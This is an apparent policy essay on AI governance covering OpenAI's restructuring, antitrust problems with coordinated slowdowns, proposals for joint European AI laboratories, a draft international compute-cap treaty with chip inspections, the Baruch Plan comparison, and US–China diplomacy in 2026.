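OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and reorganised in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the operating company and the power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the plan, attached conditions to it. A safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. An elected official can go to court if the charity abandons its purpose, a protection that Anthropic's trust does not give the public.

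OpenAI's earlier history shows the limits of a board's formal powers. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run a laboratory without staff or computing power. Fan and Nguyen (2025) use the episode to examine such governance arrangements in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review, points to the billions that investors put into both laboratories after ChatGPT appeared.

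The public has also had little part in arguments over these structures. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) observes that Elon Musk and Altman fought over OpenAI's future in terms of charity and company law, and neither took his case to Congress or the public. Warwick Business School suggests a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders to satisfy but would struggle to raise the money for frontier training because it could not sell shares. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* favours giving a wider group of people a formal role in governing AI companies. This could be combined with outside investment if investors accepted it.

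### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law can also hinder agreements to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed it the same day. Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the executives made an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less.

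The plaintiffs object to private agreements between companies to slow development. They do not object to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). They cite a July statement in which senior laboratory staff acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Safety campaigners would cite the same statement to support the opposite conclusion.

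The plaintiffs have a useful precedent in a 1978 Supreme Court decision that struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that cheap engineering is dangerous, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The plaintiffs also have to prove an agreement, however, and four executives praising an idea in public may not amount to one. Companies that merely watch and copy each other don't break the law. This makes the visible restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe easier to defend, because it depends more on fast, reliable information about rivals than on a contract. But a court might treat a deliberate exchange of such information as evidence of an agreement.

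Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one, the Associated Press reports. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, and another Law360 headline gives the administration's view: *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

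The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down looks much like a cartel to outsiders. In both, rivals promise to produce less, and customers pay more or wait longer. Under a slowdown, the leading companies would also keep their lead.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) summarises the views of unnamed antitrust experts whom the Chamber consulted in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption for joint safety work but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that limit competition. Another thought that developers had already shown they would not put safety first, and that regulation was the better answer. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

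Several of the experts favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. These are quick and easy to withdraw, but a letter binds only the department, so the four subscribers could still sue. That seems to be the best argument for a statute, which could protect agreements on testing, incident reports and capability limits, exclude anything about prices or customers, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

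A legal limit on all developers would be an even cleaner solution. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, the plaintiffs say they do not object to regulation, and elected officials would set the pace of development. A limit would take longer to enact, but an exemption from competition law could apply until it took effect.

### Would more competitors speed up the race?

Critics of antitrust action on AI argue that breaking up the leaders would leave more developers racing each other. In most theoretical models, more teams do generally mean more danger, but antitrust remedies differ in how they affect the number of developers. Blocking a merger only keeps that number from falling. Splitting a frontier laboratory in two would add another developer and narrow the leader's margin, so safety researchers have the most reason to oppose that remedy.

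Separating a cloud business from its laboratory doesn't add a developer, and it might slow development because the laboratory would have to buy computing at market prices with its own investors' money. Giving every laboratory equal access to chips would have the opposite effect, because newcomers could enter the race more cheaply. The effect of interoperability is harder to predict. It encourages newcomers by making customers easier to win, but it also makes customers harder to keep, which reduces the reward for coming first.

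Keeping the industry concentrated is a poor safety policy because a few companies are enough for a fierce race. Having fewer developers does make rules easier to enforce, since a regulator has fewer laboratories to inspect, but this helps only if the regulator inspects them.

The most defensible combination is probably to open the layers around frontier models to competition, which lowers prices there, and to put legal limits on frontier training itself, where competition pressures developers to hurry. Congress could apply such limits to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at once, but not to the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot.

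## Joint development and agreed limits between countries

A country that limits its own developers gives foreign ones a chance to overtake them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Governments could respond by building advanced AI together, as European countries built the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, or by agreeing on limits to AI development and checking one another's compliance.

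### A laboratory modelled on CERN

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed plan for a joint laboratory. It proposes that the EU and its close neighbours found the laboratory with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, the member countries and some companies would pay most of that up front, and licences and rented computing time would bring in more later.

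Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests installing about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units on no more than five campuses. Each unit combines two chips that are more than twice as fast as an H100, so all the units together could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 16 days. AI chips last about four years on average, so replacing €25 billion of equipment would cost about €6 billion a year. By contrast, CERN's main collider started up in 2008 and is still useful for physics research.

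A board of national representatives would set the strategy and appoint the director, who would run the laboratory day to day. Companies could advise but not vote. Outside universities and firms would do much of the less sensitive research, while the laboratory's own staff would do the dangerous work behind tighter security. Partner companies could get some of the rights to what they helped fund.

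The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. Once its models became too risky to publish, it would license the weights to approved firms. If the models became extremely dangerous, it would keep the weights and sell only the models' outputs. This is a sensible response to the safety objections to open weights, but the laboratory would produce something close to a public good only while it was behind the frontier. If it reached the frontier, its best model would be a club good, and the member governments would decide who could use it.

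The real CERN also has a more secure legal and financial basis. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists what made it work, including a treaty, long-term funding and a refusal of private money that protects its decisions from private interests. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form that governments could set up faster. It can take companies' money and pay competitive salaries, but it would give up some of CERN's independence.

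### A company modelled on Airbus

Joshua Tan, of the Public AI Inference Utility, thinks a research consortium is the wrong model. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues that such consortia have little access to capital and poor incentives to build something people want to use. It proposes a company that unites existing national efforts, starting with a few countries from a list that includes Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the UK. Each country would nominate an organisation, such as France's Mistral or Spain's national supercomputing centre.

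The shared company would pretrain the models and sell access under one brand. National organisations would adapt the models to their own languages, own the adapted versions and run them in local data centres, much as Iberia and Japan Airlines fly aircraft they did not build. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan add that the basic models should be open source. They think participating laboratories could then spend up to 70 per cent of their pretraining budgets on other work.

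Countries that pool their pretraining budgets can share a model that none of them could fund alone. If ten countries each spend $100 million on pretraining separately, they get ten $100 million models. If each instead puts $30 million into a common model, they share a $300 million model and each has $70 million left to adapt and distribute it. This works because one country's use of the weights doesn't stop the others from using them. Pooling saves much less on inference, since each country's users still need chips.

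Tan and colleagues would start with a three-month pilot, using ten people and about 100,000 chip-hours costing $150,000. Because that is a sixtieth of the compute used in the main Apertus training run, the pilot would adapt existing open models and test whether anyone wants the product. They also want the company to have milestones and a plan to close if it misses them. To limit political interference, no country would have a permanent quota of the work.

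They acknowledge that the comparison with Airbus is loose. In the 1960s a few airlines and air forces bought nearly all large aircraft, and governments could influence many of these buyers. Aircraft also took years to develop and stayed in service for decades. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people and replace their models every few months. Even in France, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the market in July 2025, which suggests that being capable and locally made is not enough for a product to win customers.

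### Can the middle powers do it?

The case for pooling became easier to make in 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 over a domestic cybersecurity concern. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) points out that allied countries lost access as "mere collateral damage". Customers were using the model again by August, but during the shutdown users abroad, such as hospitals, could not have known that it would come back.

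The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that such countries still have the means to compete, though not for long. It counts more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes a Canadian who works for Google in California.

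Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that middle powers are unlikely to match the two leaders at every level, from chips to applications. It recommends concentrating on industrial AI and robotics, where Europe, Japan and South Korea already have factories and operating data. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes that Britain and Canada cooperate on putting AI to use. Some companies are combining without waiting for governments. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* that the Canadian developer Cohere agreed a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April.

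European governments have started a joint laboratory, much smaller than the think tanks wanted. On 2 December 2026 seven countries launched EFAI, which Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents as a public-private initiative for sovereign AI research. It will be a non-profit with public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. That funding is roughly a thirtieth of the budget Petropoulos and colleagues think necessary. It might pay for good research on reliability or a useful open model, but probably not for staying at the frontier.

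### One more entrant in the race

President Emmanuel Macron told the Paris conference where EFAI began that Europeans had to accelerate and that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. A laboratory with that aim adds a competitor. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 62.5 per cent to 70 per cent if there is full enmity between teams, μ = 1.5 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability.

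A weak entrant may not worsen the race. In that model, when all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cares only about its lead over the second-place team, so a European joint laboratory two years behind changes nothing. It would add to the pressure only if it came close to winning, which is what its sponsors want.

It could still help indirectly, by giving its members expertise and something to offer in negotiations over limits. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) quotes an unnamed policy advocate who heard from staff at American laboratories that they want middle powers to "step up to the plate". This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with public calls for a slowdown by the companies' executives.

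A single worldwide project would avoid adding another competitor to the race. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only facility in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. The moratorium would end the race, and governments could adopt one without building the facility. Scher and colleagues think the moratorium should come first. Nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so they would allow a jointly monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the limits.

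### Why safety is under-supplied

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that countries can free-ride on AI safety, benefiting from other countries' precautions without contributing to them.

Suppose the first $1 billion of safety work is worth $8 billion to the world, and each further billion is worth half as much as the one before. The world should spend $3 billion, because the third billion is still worth $2 billion. To a country that receives 40 per cent of the benefit, the first three billions are worth $3.2 billion, $1.6 billion and $0.8 billion, so it pays for only two. A smaller country that receives 5 per cent pays for none, because even the first billion is worth only $0.4 billion to it.

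The large country in this example gains enough to supply some of the good alone, which makes the countries what economists call a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues think the leading AI powers may also gain enough to act alone. That would help with safety research, which one country can fund and everyone can use. It would help less with restraint, where safety depends on the least careful developer. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good and compared it to a dyke around an island, which keeps the water out only as well as its lowest stretch.

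Governments may also refuse to share safety methods that make models more capable. A method for making a model follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to an army. Poorer countries, which have contributed little to the danger, object that safety rules could delay the medicine or teaching that AI might bring them. An agreement that offers them nothing would make them bear part of the burden of a race between other countries.

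### What an agreement could limit

Governments could limit computing power, chips or the abilities of the models themselves.

| What to limit | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in each training run | Chips multiplied by speed and time | Better methods get more from the same compute |
| Chips outside monitored sites | Sales records and inspections | Owners may hide chips they already have |
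| Capability | Pretraining loss or tests of skills | Nobody knows the result until training is under way |

Most proposals start with compute because inspectors can count chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers how control of compute could support several arrangements. One resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and another the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament.

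Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a complete draft international agreement, with articles and commentary. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². People could keep using existing models. The limits are strict because MIRI believes catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

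| Training run | Operations | If someone proposed it under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on MixtureVitae | 3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Comma, longer run | 8 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned |

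The limit would therefore stop public models as well as commercial ones. Switzerland could not train another Apertus of the same size, and EFAI could not do the work its founders have announced. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Someone who thinks only much larger training runs are dangerous could accept the same system with a limit a thousand times higher.

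### Checking that everyone complies

Scher and colleagues propose that governments first find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, intelligence, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Owners would then have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to a monitored site.

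Large training runs are much easier to find than small ones. A developer needs about 145,000 H100s to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and these use some 200 megawatts with their cooling. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in the same time takes only 290 H100s, which cost about $9 million and use less than half a megawatt, so a developer could hide them in a factory.

At a declared site, inspectors would have to establish what the chips are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit described one way to do this. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a record of every training run. Inspectors pick some chips at random, check that the fingerprints match the records, and repeat short pieces of the training to see whether they get the same weights. If a fraction f of the chips is doing secret work and inspectors check k of them, the chance of picking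 at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 1 per cent of them for a banned training run. Checking 300 chips at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the secret ones. But those 1,000 chips could complete the run in 29 days, so inspectors would have to visit about once a month or use equipment to monitor the site continuously. The draft gives inspectors continuing physical access until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Inspectors must also tell dangerous work from harmless work, which Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, says is particularly difficult.

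Better training methods would gradually make these limits ineffective. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would need nearly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years of such progress, the same chips could match the capability of today's banned run in 67 days, and a few years later inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

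For this reason the draft also restricts research on more efficient training, and this restriction is its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. At monitored sites, developers could use only approved methods. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. A ban on publishing would be fairly easy to enforce, but it would be harder to stop researchers from working out ideas in private, since this would not show up in electricity use.

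Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members could eventually take other steps to disrupt a dangerous project. False alarms make this risky. Suppose 1,000 sites use enough electricity to hide a banned cluster, and five of them are hiding one. A method that detects 95 per cent of real clusters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent sites would produce about 25 alarms, 20 of them false. Flagged sites should therefore be inspected before anyone imposes a penalty, let alone uses force.

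Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the draft would probably suffice if governments adopted it then. They warned that once somebody had trained a model able to do much of AI research, limits on training would not be enough, and inspectors would have to control inference too. AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so governments may have to include those more intrusive rules from the start.

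### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to put nuclear technology under international control. In March 1946 a government committee advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that inspections alone could not prevent a secret bomb programme, because countries would use the same mines and plants for peaceful purposes. It recommended an international authority that would run the dangerous activities itself. Only the authority would be allowed to mine uranium, for example, so anyone else caught mining it would clearly be breaking the rules.

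Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's appointed negotiator, presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June. The authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect the rest, and do its own research to stay ahead of any country that cheated. Violators would face punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge.

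Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months. They would settle inspection later and keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a Soviet veto could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

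Much of the disagreement was over the order of the steps. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could see what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union also expected America's friends to dominate the authority. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any version.

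A modern agreement would have some advantages over one in 1946. Satellites can find large data centres, whereas hardly anyone could see inside the Soviet Union then. The United States and China are also much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons, so both could stop at the same time. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures.

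The motives for cheating also differ. Secretly building a bomb gave a country a weapon it could control, but a country that secretly builds a superintelligence it can't control may destroy itself along with everyone else. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat. The whole case for a strict agreement depends on that belief, and Scher and colleagues accept that the American and Chinese governments do not yet hold it strongly enough.

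In other ways AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Companies own most of the chips and earn money from them, whereas hardly anyone made a living from uranium in 1946. Model weights are also far easier to copy than bombs. And the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall that quickly.

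### Who would control the controllers

The international authority Baruch proposed for atomic energy would have held more power over that technology than any company has over AI. A worldwide AI laboratory would raise the same problem, because a group that took control of it would have no rival. Leo XIV's call to take AI out of the hands of monopolies would also apply to an international monopoly.

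The European plan spreads power more widely but not equally, because Petropoulos and colleagues would weight votes partly by investment. If 33 countries joined, with half the votes shared equally and half allocated by investment, a country that paid 20 per cent of the budget would get 11.5 per cent of the votes, and one that paid 0.2 per cent would get 1.6 per cent. Citizens would influence the laboratory only through their governments. Any country that hosts a campus could seize it in a crisis, which is a good reason to have campuses in several countries.

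The MIRI draft concentrates decision-making much more. Its executive council would begin with only the United States and China, which could invite others. Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic because those two countries have to agree anyway and a small council can change the rules quickly. But India or Brazil would have to admit inspectors under rules that two foreign governments could rewrite. Access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses would partly compensate them, as help with civilian nuclear technology did under the NPT.

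Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be far worse. This argument works only for readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

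People also disagree about how the limits would end. A commenter on *New report*, a LessWrong post about the draft, responds to the complaint that it has no exit plan by saying that its governing body could change the rules. That is true, but a body whose importance depends on the limits may be slow to lift them. It would help if the limits expired unless members renewed them. It would also help to keep inspection separate from development, because a laboratory that inspects itself has a strong incentive to overlook problems.

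### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are still far from either a worldwide laboratory or a cap. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

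On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Later that month Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined a French-led AI defence centre that will share good practice and try to anticipate advances, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026).

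The states whose Geneva meeting Leo had addressed in October agreed on 21 November to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that they gave experts two years and did not decide whether the rules would be binding. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). After Baruch's speech, governments took 11 years to create the IAEA and 22 to open the NPT for signature.

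A year is probably enough to agree on a declaration, and perhaps to set up a small body that collects incident reports. It is too short to build a system that counts the world's chips, which would need American and Chinese agreement and thousands of trained inspectors. The incident channel between the two countries may be the most useful step so far. Officials who use it will learn whether they can believe what the other side tells them, which Baruch and Gromyko had no way to find out. It does not commit either country to slow down.
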